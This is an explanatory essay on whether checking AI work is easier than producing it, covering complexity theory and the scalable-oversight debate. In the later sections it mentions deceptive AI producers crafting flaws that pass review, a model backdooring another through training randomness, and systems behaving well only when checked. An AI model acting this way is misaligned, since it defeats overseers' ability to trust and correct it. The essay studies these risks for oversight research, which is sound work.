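# Is verification easier than generation? Whether checking the parts of an AI system can give safety guarantees that checking a single model cannot

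## What it means to check, to produce and to divide a system into parts

Generation means finding or making a solution, such as a proof, a program, a plan or an answer. Verification means deciding whether a given solution meets a stated requirement. In Sudoku, for example, filling in the grid is generation and checking the finished grid for repeated digits is verification. Computer scientists have compared the difficulty of the two tasks since the early 1970s. The comparison now matters to AI safety because AI systems increasingly do work that the people responsible for them could not do themselves and cannot easily judge. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger AI system. Most of these methods depend on verification being easier than generation, and many also depend on dividing the work, or the system that does it, into parts small enough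 to check.

### The factors of 8051

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. The simplest method is trial division, which means dividing 8051 by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one leaves no remainder. The first that does is 83, the 23rd prime, and the quotient is 97, so producing the answer this way takes 23 divisions. Someone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication.

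The wording of the request is the *specification*, the exact statement of what a solution must do. Small changes to it can affect which answers pass and how they must be checked. Without the words "greater than 1", the useless answer 1 × 8051 would pass. If the request were for two prime numbers, the checker would have to divide 83 and 97 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 to rule out smaller factors, besides multiplying them.

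The gap between the two tasks widens quickly with size. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives a 270-digit number and its two 135-digit prime factors, which were found with the AI model Claude. Trial division would have to test roughly 10^132 primes to reach the smaller factor. Other methods are far faster, but factoring a 250-digit number in 2020 still took thousands of computers several months (Hall, *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). Multiplying Weis's two factors by the method taught in school takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a moment.

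The number 83 also serves as a *certificate* for the claim that 8051 is not prime. A certificate is extra material that makes a claim or a solution easier to check. The party that supplies it is the *prover*, and the weaker party that decides whether to accept is the *verifier*. Two properties make a verifier's procedure trustworthy. It is *complete* if every true claim has some certificate that the procedure accepts, and *sound* if it rejects every false claim, whatever certificate comes with it. In symbols, let V(x, w) be the verdict on claim x with certificate w. Completeness means that for every true x there is a w with V(x, w) = accept; soundness means that for every false x and every w, V(x, w) = reject. Each property is worthless alone. A procedure that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound. (In interactive proofs, where the verifier may question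 the prover over several rounds, both definitions allow a small probability of error.)

### NP and the P versus NP question

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, turns this contrast into a mathematical question. A procedure counts as fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. An exponential such as 2^n grows much faster. For n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

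The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, because there are only 44,850 pairs to look up. Nobody knows a method for finding one that is significantly faster than trying every set of 300.

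Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds, so that a computer can also quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Tens of thousands of problems, including the search for a group of friends, are NP-complete, which means that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all of NP. Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long.

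Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), but the question was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Basu and Sabin quote, feels that one "is not far". Aaronson's optimism followed a run of AI results, including a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each released on the same day in November, as he recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

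The question concerns how effort grows in the hardest cases as inputs get longer, so a theoretical answer may say little about practical difficulty. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example. It held that any method for 3-SAT must take exponential time. 3-SAT is an NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. Anthropic and OpenAI both disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, though as far as anyone knows 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

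Factoring is in NP because factors are easy to check, but nobody has shown that it is NP-complete, so a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that factoring is hard. Nobody has published a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers, but that may change. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The gap in the 8051 example therefore depends on the methods people know, and no theorem guarantees it.

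### Showing one solution and ruling out every flaw

The definition of NP requires a certificate for every "yes" answer but not for a "no". A single example proves that a solution exists, while a proof that none exists has to rule out every candidate.

The number 8053 is prime, and no single division can show this the way dividing by 83 showed that 8051 is not. The direct way to prove it is to divide 8053 by all 24 primes up to 89 and find that none divides it evenly. The same asymmetry applies to programs and safety plans. One input that crashes a program proves that it has a flaw, but a thousand inputs on which it runs well don't establish what happens on the others.

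Mathematics sometimes makes a search unnecessary. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* mentions Pratt certificates, which prove that a number is prime without any search for its factors. For 8053 the certificate can consist of the number 2 and the factorisation 8052 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61. The checker confirms that 2^8052 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8053, and that none of 2^(8052/2), 2^(8052/3), 2^(8052/11) and 2^(8052/61) does. The powers of 2 therefore leave 8052 different remainders before they repeat, which is possible only if 8053 is prime. The checker must also know that 3, 11 and 61 are prime, which is the same task on a smaller scale. The 24 divisions are quicker for a number as small as 8053, but they become unmanageable for a number with hundreds of digits, while the certificate can still be checked.

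Cook also points to certificates of infeasibility, which prove that a set of requirements has no solution. Suppose x must be at least 3, y at least 2, and x + y at most 4. Adding the first two requirements shows that x + y must be at least 5, which contradicts the third, so there is no need to try any values. Such certificates depend on the particular structure of the problem. Nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would work in general for claims like "Facebook contains no group of 300 mutual friends". Whether a short certificate must always exist for such claims is another open question, known as NP versus coNP.

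### Four tasks that share the name "verification"

Much confusion comes from using one word for tasks of very different difficulty. A program that factors numbers can illustrate all of them.

The simplest kind of check is testing an output against a criterion. If a program returns 83 and 97 as factors of 8051, the user can multiply them to check the answer. This doesn't show whether the program's later outputs will be correct. The test also requires a criterion that someone can apply, which exists for factors and Sudoku grids but is harder to state for a summary or a research plan.

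Checking a proof supplied with a claim is different, because the checker follows someone else's reasoning and need not discover any. *Proof assistants* such as Lean, which are programs that check each step of a formal proof, have made this possible for proofs that no person has read. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, gives a Lean proof of about 35,000 lines that a certain kind of fast factoring algorithm exists. A reader who trusts Lean has to check only the 13 lines that state the theorem. Those lines are the specification, and they need careful checking because, as Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Lean may be verifying a theorem other than the one its users intended.

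Deciding whether an arbitrary object has a property is harder still, because nobody chose the object to be easy to check and it need not come with a proof. An app store faces this problem if it accepts programs from anyone and must determine whether each one ever leaks a user's contacts. A fast general procedure exists for some properties, such as whether a number is prime, but no general procedure of any speed can exist for others, such as whether a program ever halts.

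Certifying a system's behaviour on every input starts from one particular system, which its makers may have designed with the proof in mind. The mathematical version, *formal verification*, means proving that a program, or a model of a system, meets its specification for all allowed inputs. Suppose the factoring program keeps a list of the factors it has found and a number m still to be factored, which starts equal to the input N. Whenever the program finds a divisor of m, it adds the divisor to the list and divides m by it. The product of m and all the listed factors is therefore N at the start and after every step. If the program stops only when m is 1, the listed factors must then multiply to N, and this argument covers every N. A full proof must also show that the factors are prime and that the program stops.

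### Guarantees and test results

That short argument about m covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. A program that accepts 64-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take more than 580 years. Testers therefore try a sample, which supports a statement about probability. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, the chance that it passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. Passing all 3,000 is thus good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but almost no evidence against a fault that appears on a single input out of 10^19.

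The calculation also assumes that inputs in use resemble those in the test. This assumption fails if an attacker searches for the one bad input or if circumstances change in a way nobody foresaw. The textbook chapter *Oversight* similarly distinguishes between checking that an AI system behaves correctly in specific situations and giving solid evidence that it will do so in every possible situation, including new ones.

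A guarantee applies only to the specification as written and to the proof's model of the machine, and it assumes that the proof checker works. If the processor multiplies wrongly, the factoring program may print a false answer even though the theorem about it remains true. Within those conditions, a guarantee covers every allowed input, unlike a test result.

### Three things that people divide

*Decomposition*, or division into parts, is as ambiguous as *verification*. It can mean dividing an argument into subclaims. For example, the Pratt certificate breaks the claim that 8053 is prime into subclaims, and five people could each check one of the powers of 2 without seeing the others' work. If every subclaim is true and together they imply the conclusion, the conclusion is true, no matter who wrote the argument or why.

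Dividing a working process means doing the work in steps that each produce a result that can be inspected. An AI system that repairs a program might locate the fault, propose a change, write a test and run it, with a person or another program examining each result before the next step begins. These inspections cover only that repair, so the intermediate results of the next job will have to be inspected too.

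The third possibility is to divide the system itself into *components*, each with its own inputs, outputs and requirement. In a self-driving car, one component might detect obstacles, another plan a path, and a third control the brakes. The brake controller could be required to stop the car within a set distance whenever the planner sends a stop signal. Engineers can check the controller separately, and their findings apply to every journey on which their assumptions about the road and the car's speed hold.

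A *monolithic model* has no such components. It is one trained network that goes from input to output, such as from camera image to steering and braking, with no internal divisions designed for inspection. It has layers and often billions of numerical parameters, but nobody has specified what any particular group of them must do. A monolithic model can be any size. The other two kinds of division are still possible. A monolithic language model can write an argument in numbered subclaims or work through a task in steps, and a reader can check what it writes, even though the network itself is undivided.

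### The two assumptions in dispute

*Oversight* lists two properties that scalable oversight depends on: verification has to be easier than generation, and tasks should preferably, though not necessarily, be decomposable. Plans for safe AI contain stronger and weaker versions of both ideas. The version of the first that matters for safety is that checking takes less ability or effort than producing for the work people want to hand over to AI. That includes work with no precise specification and work by a system that may be trying to mislead its checker. The second assumption is that dividing a system into parts lets people establish things about its behaviour that nobody could establish about a monolithic model. Neither assumption implies the other. Someone can think AI-written proofs are easy to check but doubt that modules help, or distrust human judgement of AI work but still want every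 system built from components with provable requirements.

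## Whether checking is easier than producing: the case for and the case against

Much of the argument about the first assumption took place on internet forums about AI safety between 2022 and 2025. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who helped develop training AI systems on human feedback, think checking is easier than producing for most of the work people would hand over to AI. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about the dangers of advanced AI, doubt that checking is easier for the work that matters most. The two sides disagree partly because they apply the words "checking" and "producing" to different tasks. They also disagree about facts, such as how often a serious flaw goes unnoticed.

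### The argument from everyday delegation

Christiano thinks people believe checking is easier more because they constantly rely on work they could not have done themselves than because of complexity theory. Commenting on Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he pointed out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that he can tell whether software is useful to him more easily than he could write it. These examples are relevant to AI because they are cases where people already delegate work.

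Christiano made a broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He read Yudkowsky as arguing that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano replied that in research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He supported this only by appealing to practical experience.

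Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, listed cases where checking is easier than producing in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. Employers judge their staff in far less time than the job takes, and if their judgements were no better than chance, companies that stopped evaluating staff would outcompete the rest.

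Leike's only example with figures is NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet review committees agreed 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper. This is good evidence that short reviews carry information, though two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree on 62.5 percent of them. Two committees can also agree on a wrong decision. Leike limits his claim to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

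He also lists exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements need a laboratory to find out what a pill contains, and the market is full of products that are contaminated or contain too little of the active ingredient. Signing one's name is also easier than judging whether a signature is genuine.

### A program that halts

Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing rests on a biased sample, since NP by definition leaves out problems whose solutions are hard to check. He argues that P ≠ NP could at most support the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

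His counterexample is a request for a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Producing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text. D runs forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H outputs that it does not. H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

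In the 1950s Henry Rice extended this result to every property that depends only on what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none do. For example, suppose someone could always decide whether a program prints 0 on every input. Given any program P, they could write a program Q that ignores its input, runs P to the end, discards the result and prints 0. Q prints 0 on every input exactly when P halts, so they could also decide whether P halts. For the same reason, no method can always decide whether a program meets a requirement such as "never reveals the password".

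Both theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs, but they don't imply that any particular program is hard to judge. As a commenter on Wentworth's post observed, a program with no loops and no calls to itself must halt, and a checker can easily confirm that it has neither.

### What counts as producing, and what counts as checking

Several commenters objected that Wentworth had changed the meaning of the words. In the usual comparison, the producer has to solve a problem set by someone else, but in the halting example the producer chooses the program and the checker has to handle whatever program it is given. One commenter proposed products of two primes as a clearer case of the same reversal. A producer who starts with 83 and 97 can make 8051 with one multiplication, while a checker given only 8051 has to factor it to learn that it is such a product.

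Another commenter traced the mistake to the word "verify", which in complexity theory means checking a proof supplied with the solution. Wentworth's producer supplies a program but no proof that it halts. If the checker may demand a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow, checking becomes easy by construction. For halting, the proof can be a single number. If the producer states that the program stops within a million steps, the checker can run it for a million steps to confirm. Leike's own exceptions include an encrypted picture of a dog, which is easy to make but very hard to recognise, unless the producer also supplies the key.

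A third, more technical reply assumed an algorithm A that, given any claim of some type, finds a certificate or reports that none exists. A checker can ignore whatever the prover sends, run A on the claim, and accept if A finds a certificate. This takes no more computation than producing a certificate, so checking is never harder than producing for a fixed problem when the proof system can be chosen freely. The argument is valid, but it is of little help to an overseer weaker than the system being inspected. The overseer may not have A, or the computing power to run it, and has no reason to trust a copy supplied by the prover.

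This dispute is about definitions, and each side is right under its own. The definition that matters for safety is the one that fits the given case of oversight. An overseer who sets the task and can insist on a proof has the easier job Wentworth's critics describe. Someone who receives a finished program or a trained network, with no proof and no say in how it was made, has the job Wentworth describes.

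### A theorem that favours the checker

*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves that checking is easier than producing for one task, establishing facts about a given program. The paper considers a fixed set of statements about programs, such as "the output is never greater than 100". An analyser takes a program and returns a statement about it. A verifier takes a program and a proposed statement and answers either "true" or "don't know". An analyser is sound if the statements it returns are true, and a verifier is sound, as before, if it never accepts a false statement.

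By Rice's theorem, no sound analyser always finds the strongest true statement about what a program computes, and no sound verifier confirms every true one, unless each statement considered holds for all programs or for none. The comparison is therefore between imperfect tools. Cousot and colleagues count an analyser and a verifier as equally powerful if they can establish the same statements about the same programs.

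An analyser can always do a verifier's job. Someone runs it on the program and looks at whether the statement it returns implies the proposed one. If the set of statements is finite, a verifier can also do the analyser's job, because someone can submit every statement in turn and keep the strongest that passes. (The verifier has to meet some modest conditions. For example, if it can prove two statements, it must also be able to prove a statement that combines them.)

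When there are infinitely many statements, a verifier can exist even though an analyser of equal power cannot. Take the statements "the program halts on input 0 within n steps" for every whole number n, plus one empty statement that is true of all programs. A verifier for these is easy to build, since it only has to run the program for n steps. An analyser of equal power would have to return the exact number of steps for each program that halts, and the empty statement for each program that never does. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

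Halting thus supports opposite conclusions in the two arguments. In this argument, the producer has to find n for a program someone else chose, and the checker is given n. In Wentworth's, the producer chooses the program, and the checker isn't given n.

The theorem is narrower than the slogan in other ways. It concerns what is possible, regardless of the time or computing power needed, so a finite set may contain far more statements than anyone could try. The paper also states the result for every infinite set of statements, but the proof covers only the set just described. Some infinite sets behave differently. Suppose the verifier can prove, for each program, at least one statement of the form "the program's text is at most n characters long". An analyser can then try n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and will eventually reach a statement that the verifier accepts.

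### Sending unclear work back

Christiano's main reply to the halting example was that, in practice, a customer can reject work that is hard to check and ask for something easier. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to make and check, but checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". The customer can avoid this by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, which halts only if those axioms are inconsistent. Christiano would tell the producer to try again.

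In the terms of the previous section, he gives up completeness to keep soundness. His checker rejects some good work, but the only consequence is that more attempts are needed. Another commenter noted that websites already work this way. It is hard to judge whether a piece of HTML, the code of web pages, is harmless, so most sites don't accept it from users and offer a much simpler formatting language instead.

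If the producer can keep trying until something passes, a checker can be useful even when it rejects many good attempts, as long as it accepts few bad ones. Suppose one attempt in ten is good, and the checker accepts half of the good attempts and 1 percent of the bad ones. The producer then needs about 17 attempts on average, and the accepted attempt is good with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 percent. If the checker instead accepts 10 percent of the bad attempts, that probability falls to 36 percent.

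These figures also assume that the producer's bad attempts are honest mistakes. A producer who wants to deceive will look for bad work that passes, so the 1 percent no longer describes what the checker receives. Wentworth made this objection in reply to the sand pile. He wrote that an adversary may search for cases that fool the person as well as the formal test, and a person who is fooled has no reason to send the work back.

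### Adversaries and requirements that cover every input

Wentworth thinks the halting example is hard because the checker has to be right about every possible program. Borderline cases and adversaries both make this difficult. This is easy to miss in everyday life because people prefer problems whose solutions they can check. Those problems are the easiest to outsource and so the most likely to be profitable.

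AI developers have a similar reason to prefer such problems. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei argues that the asymmetry has become one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successful attempts, works in a general sense. For example, he says, a team of engineers takes years to write a website like Instagram, but others can quickly check that it works. This is true of what a visitor can see, such as whether photographs load, but not of whether the site would withstand every attack.

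Wentworth reinterpreted Christiano's everyday cases along these lines. He argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried the death penalty, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the death penalty, so a fair comparison has to hold both tasks to the same standard.

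Christiano conceded that people catch only some fraud, but said that delegation to AI needs only a meaningful probability of catching it. Whether he is right depends on how much harm one undetected failure can do. If each fraud has a 30 percent chance of discovery, someone who commits ten has less than a 3 percent chance of escaping detection altogether, but the first still succeeds 70 percent of the time. That may be tolerable for expense claims, where the employer can recover the money later, but it would not be for an AI system that could do irreversible damage by succeeding once.

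The exchange about software went furthest. Wentworth said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano agreed that this is true of arbitrary software, and explained it by the position of the two sides: an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw in one place, while a defender has to search everywhere. But he thought the comparison could then be applied a second time. Finding a security hole may be extremely hard, yet confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. An overseer could therefore have other AI systems search for holes and only judge their reports. Leike gave the same example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People cannot reliably find all the subtle bugs in a large body of code written by a language model, but if another model points to a possible bug, they can judge far more easily whether it is one.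 (Later experiments with AI-written critiques have tested this.)

One commenter objected that an AI system that points out problems lets its users fix them one after another, but they want to know that no problems remain, and nobody has made that easier to verify. Christiano's method gives a short certificate that code has a hole, but no certificate that it has none. If the search finds nothing, an overseer can rely on the result only to the extent that the searchers were able to find the flaws and willing to report them.

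Another participant suggested splitting the debate into two claims and thought both were probably true. The first is that doing something correctly for all inputs is harder than doing it for one. The second is that finding a revealing example is harder than confirming it once found. The two claims apply to different parts of an overseer's work. A further commenter noted that checking whether a plan is free of hidden messages is closer to coNP than to NP, because the plan itself does not show their absence. Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to seize power may be closer to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class includes working out who wins certain two-player games, and nobody knows how to give short certificates for its hardest problems.

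Leike accepts part of the argument about adversaries. He points out that a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in another AI model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and that a reviewer who didn't know this trick would approve the training code. He also leaves open whether judging code is easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it, a restriction that might be necessary if the code could contain an attack. Rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier, he writes, than finding a hidden flaw in it.

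### Failures that nobody recognises

Christiano challenged others to produce an example of software with a vulnerability where even the claim that it exists is very hard to verify. Nobody in the discussion did, and the two men drew different conclusions from this.

Wentworth argued that a lack of known cases is, at most, very weak evidence that such flaws are rare. If they were common, people would still mostly fail to notice them, and even someone who was shown one would struggle to confirm that it was an example.

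The strength of this point depends on the chance that someone would have recognised a case by now if cases were common. Suppose a person initially considers "common" and "rare" equally likely, and that nobody would have found a case if they were rare. If the chance of recognition is 10 percent, the absence of known cases raises the probability of "rare" only from 50 to 53 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, the probability rises to 91 percent.

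Christiano's last reply in the exchange in effect lists ways to raise that chance. He said the question is whether checking is hard relative to producing, not whether some flaw is impossible to notice. People can therefore look for flaws that take an hour to confirm once pointed out, then ten hours, then a hundred, and for flaws that only experts can confirm. They can also try to construct examples on purpose, or work in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, if Alice reports a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can settle the matter by breaking into the system.

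The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write C code that looks innocent but does something malicious, had already provided some evidence of this type. Christiano had looked at some of the results and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. This supports his view for short programs written by humans, but it is weaker evidence about very large programs or authors more capable than their reviewers.

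Wentworth offered jury trials as evidence for his side. He said juries are notoriously unreliable, which suggests that an ordinary juror can't confirm an error in one lawyer's case even when another lawyer points it out. A commenter replied that courts may explain the criteria badly, or jurors may ignore them, and in either case we can't tell from the verdict how well jurors can follow an argument. The example would support Wentworth's side only if someone separated these causes from an inability to follow arguments.

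This disagreement is about facts, unlike the one about the halting example. It is about how many flaws are still hard to confirm after someone has pointed them out, and how quickly that number grows as the producer becomes more capable.

### Easier, and easy

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his differences with Christiano to how easy they think checking is. His best guess was that Christiano believes checking is generally easy, which makes delegation look workable almost everywhere. Wentworth believes the opposite. He expects that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would find flaws that he had not noticed, that made his life worse, and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't know to look for such flaws, the flaws don't affect what they buy, and manufacturers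 have little reason to remove them. He likewise expects alignment research done by AI to contain important flaws that the people who ordered it did not know to look for.

The observation that buyers miss flaws in household goods may be correct, but Christiano's claim can still be true, because it says that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy. Suppose that finding a refrigerator's hidden flaws takes 100 hours and designing a better refrigerator takes 100,000. Checking is then a thousand times easier than producing, but still too hard for a buyer with one hour to spare. To show that checking is no easier than producing, Wentworth would have to argue that the buyer could make a better refrigerator at least as easily as find the flaws in this one.

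If people check an AI's work without help, checking must be easy enough for them to do well. If they have AI assistants about as capable as the system under inspection, it may be enough for checking to be easier than producing. Leike relies on this when he writes that assisted humans would have an advantage over similarly smart AI producers, and that people could use this advantage to train systems on harder and harder tasks. The plan then depends on the assistants being honest, or on people being able to confirm what the assistants report.

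Commenters also questioned how bad the goods are. One said that anyone could improve almost any product with enough effort, so the claim means little unless it specifies how much effort. They also reported that research into popular products mostly turns up clever features that buyers had not appreciated. Wentworth agreed that his claim is testable, but said that testing it would take a lot of work because it would require investigating many products in depth. A fair test would also have to include the cost of each improvement, since a buyer may reasonably prefer a cheap chair with a known defect.

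He gave a further reason for pessimism in the same discussion, saying that most practical problems are not in NP at all. For example, he cannot write down a formula that is true exactly when a refrigerator is the best one to buy by his own long-term values. A mathematical proof would not help, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. He also described cases in which the checker lacks information, such as a worker who wants to know whether he did his part correctly after a product made by 100 people has failed.

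The reply was that the refrigerator poses a conceptual difficulty, not an algorithmic one. Counting all the solutions of a logical formula is probably outside NP too, but it can be done slowly by trying every possibility. Nobody can describe any method, however slow, for computing the best refrigerator for Wentworth, so complexity theory does not apply to the choice and supports neither side. The lack of a clear requirement also makes producing harder, because the producer cannot aim at the best refrigerator without knowing what would make it best. This lack therefore counts against the claim that checking is easy, but leaves open whether checking is easier than producing.

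### Judging alignment research

Leike defended the principle to support his plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as people or better, and have human researchers spend their time evaluating its output. He claims only that his examples strongly suggest the principle holds for alignment research, not that they prove it. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, this would be a problem for human research too. Someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked, and every AI developer would have to find one independently.

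Yudkowsky doubts that people can tell good work in this field from bad. He imagines the foundation Open Philanthropy holding an essay contest about its own mistakes on AI risk, where the judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them that the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks. He asks how anyone could use such verdicts to train an AI system with better views on alignment than the judges have. Training would reward whatever persuades the judges. On this view, Leike's argument about human research gets the danger backwards, because people would be convinced too easily and adopt a proposal that did not work.

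A forum commenter expressed a similar worry as a count. There are 2^10000 strings of 10,000 bits. Suppose that 2^200 of them are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 are correct. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would be right with probability 2^-100, which is practically never. But this argument applies equally to human authors, whose persuasive proposals are surely not all worthless. People mostly try to find out what is true rather than choosing at random among everything that would persuade a reviewer, so their proposals are far better than the count suggests. Whether the count is a better guide to AI systems depends on whether they will produce their proposals in a similar way.

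The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), treats this as a difference between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. One can check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by studying it or by finding out who wrote it and how. People usually do both when judging a colleague's research, because they have good reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. They may lack that reason with an AI system, so they have to examine its output more thoroughly. This weakens Leike's comparison with human research, since people may be able to recognise a solution from someone they trust but fail to notice a convincing fake.

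Carlsmith also thinks the answer varies with the type of research. Some work aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model flatters its users or cheats on its tests, and anyone can see whether the number has moved. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. Researchers have to interpret results and decide which experiments to run next, but they can test an interpretation by checking its predictions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating this kind of research, because scientists have a strong record of judging such work and because companies that want to automate biology or physics will have to solve the same evaluation problems.

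Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, such as a strategy for safely building a much more capable system, or a proposal for oversight that nobody can yet test. Reviewers can evaluate such work only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy and political debate work the same way, and disagreements in them last far longer than in the experimental sciences. Researchers already disagree about which human work on alignment is good. Dividing the review among more people may not help either. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could judge a new piece of string theory, even if someone broke the task into small parts and AI systems debated the relevant points for them.

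Carlsmith proposes beginning with research that people can evaluate. He is cautiously optimistic that building a first automated researcher, about as good as the best human experts, does not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Many such systems could then run experiments on methods of oversight, including methods for judging conceptual work. Yudkowsky's question would still arise when the systems move from work that people can check to work that they cannot. Carlsmith calls this a problem of understanding generalisation, meaning how a system's behaviour in one domain carries over to another. Researchers can study it by observing how systems behave and examining their internal workings. A system that intended to deceive them could behave well wherever it expected to be checked, so he considers detecting such systems an especially important part of judging the process.

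## The case for building AI from parts that people can inspect

It is easier to judge how a piece of work was produced if the process was designed to be inspected. Several researchers have proposed building AI this way, so that oversight depends less on judging the finished result. Eric Drexler would divide a large task among separate systems with different jobs. The research nonprofit Ought wanted developers to supervise each step of a system's work, and Christiano proposed splitting hard questions into easier ones. The company Conjecture went furthest, proposing to build the system itself from blocks that people understand.

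### Services and agencies

Most early writing about advanced AI imagined a single agent that makes its own plans and carries them out. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of AI as a collection of services instead. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Such tasks include translating a book and developing a new AI service. A collection that includes services that develop new services can grow to cover any task people want done, even if no single system in it does everything.

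Drexler thought the workings of trained networks might stay opaque, so he looked for control at the boundaries between services. A component cannot pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages, so developers can limit what it does by limiting what it receives. They can also monitor which other services it uses. A system that organises food production can be expected to use cooking and delivery services, but a request to a service that synthesises neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

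In a later article, Drexler developed this into what he calls the open agency model. Someone gives a goal to several generative models, which propose different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while separate systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Because one system makes the plan and another carries it out, the plan has to be passed between them, and critics can read it first. A single agent's plan, by contrast, may exist only as activity inside a network. Drexler notes that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection, which is the same remedy Christiano offered for work that is hard to check.

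The model describes roles rather than a collection of small, simple AI systems, and Drexler warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". A large, opaque and extremely capable AI model could fill any or all of the roles. People and AI critics inspect the goals, plans, objections and reports that pass between the parts, and may know nothing about what happens inside each part. Drexler expects this to make imperfectly aligned systems safer to use and their failures less catastrophic. This claim about fault tolerance is weaker than a guarantee covering every input.

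### One drug trial, planned in two ways

Drexler thinks drug development is one of the tasks best suited to an agency. Suppose a company has $30 million and two years to test whether a new pill lowers blood pressure.

It could give the goal to an undivided agent with access to its email, accounts and databases. The agent designs the trial, signs up hospitals, collects the data and reports that the pill works. Staff can read the report and the records of emails and payments. But to learn why the agent enrolled 60 patients per group, or why it excluded people with kidney disease, they have to ask the agent and trust its answer. They may discover a bad choice only when the trial fails or the pill harms someone.

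Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagined a more extreme case in *The Value Learning Problem*, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer kidnaps people to experiment on because nothing in its goal forbids it. Drexler replies that nobody has a good reason to hand all of biomedical research to one system. The work already consists of very different jobs, such as running experiments, allocating money, reviewing proposals and regulating the results.

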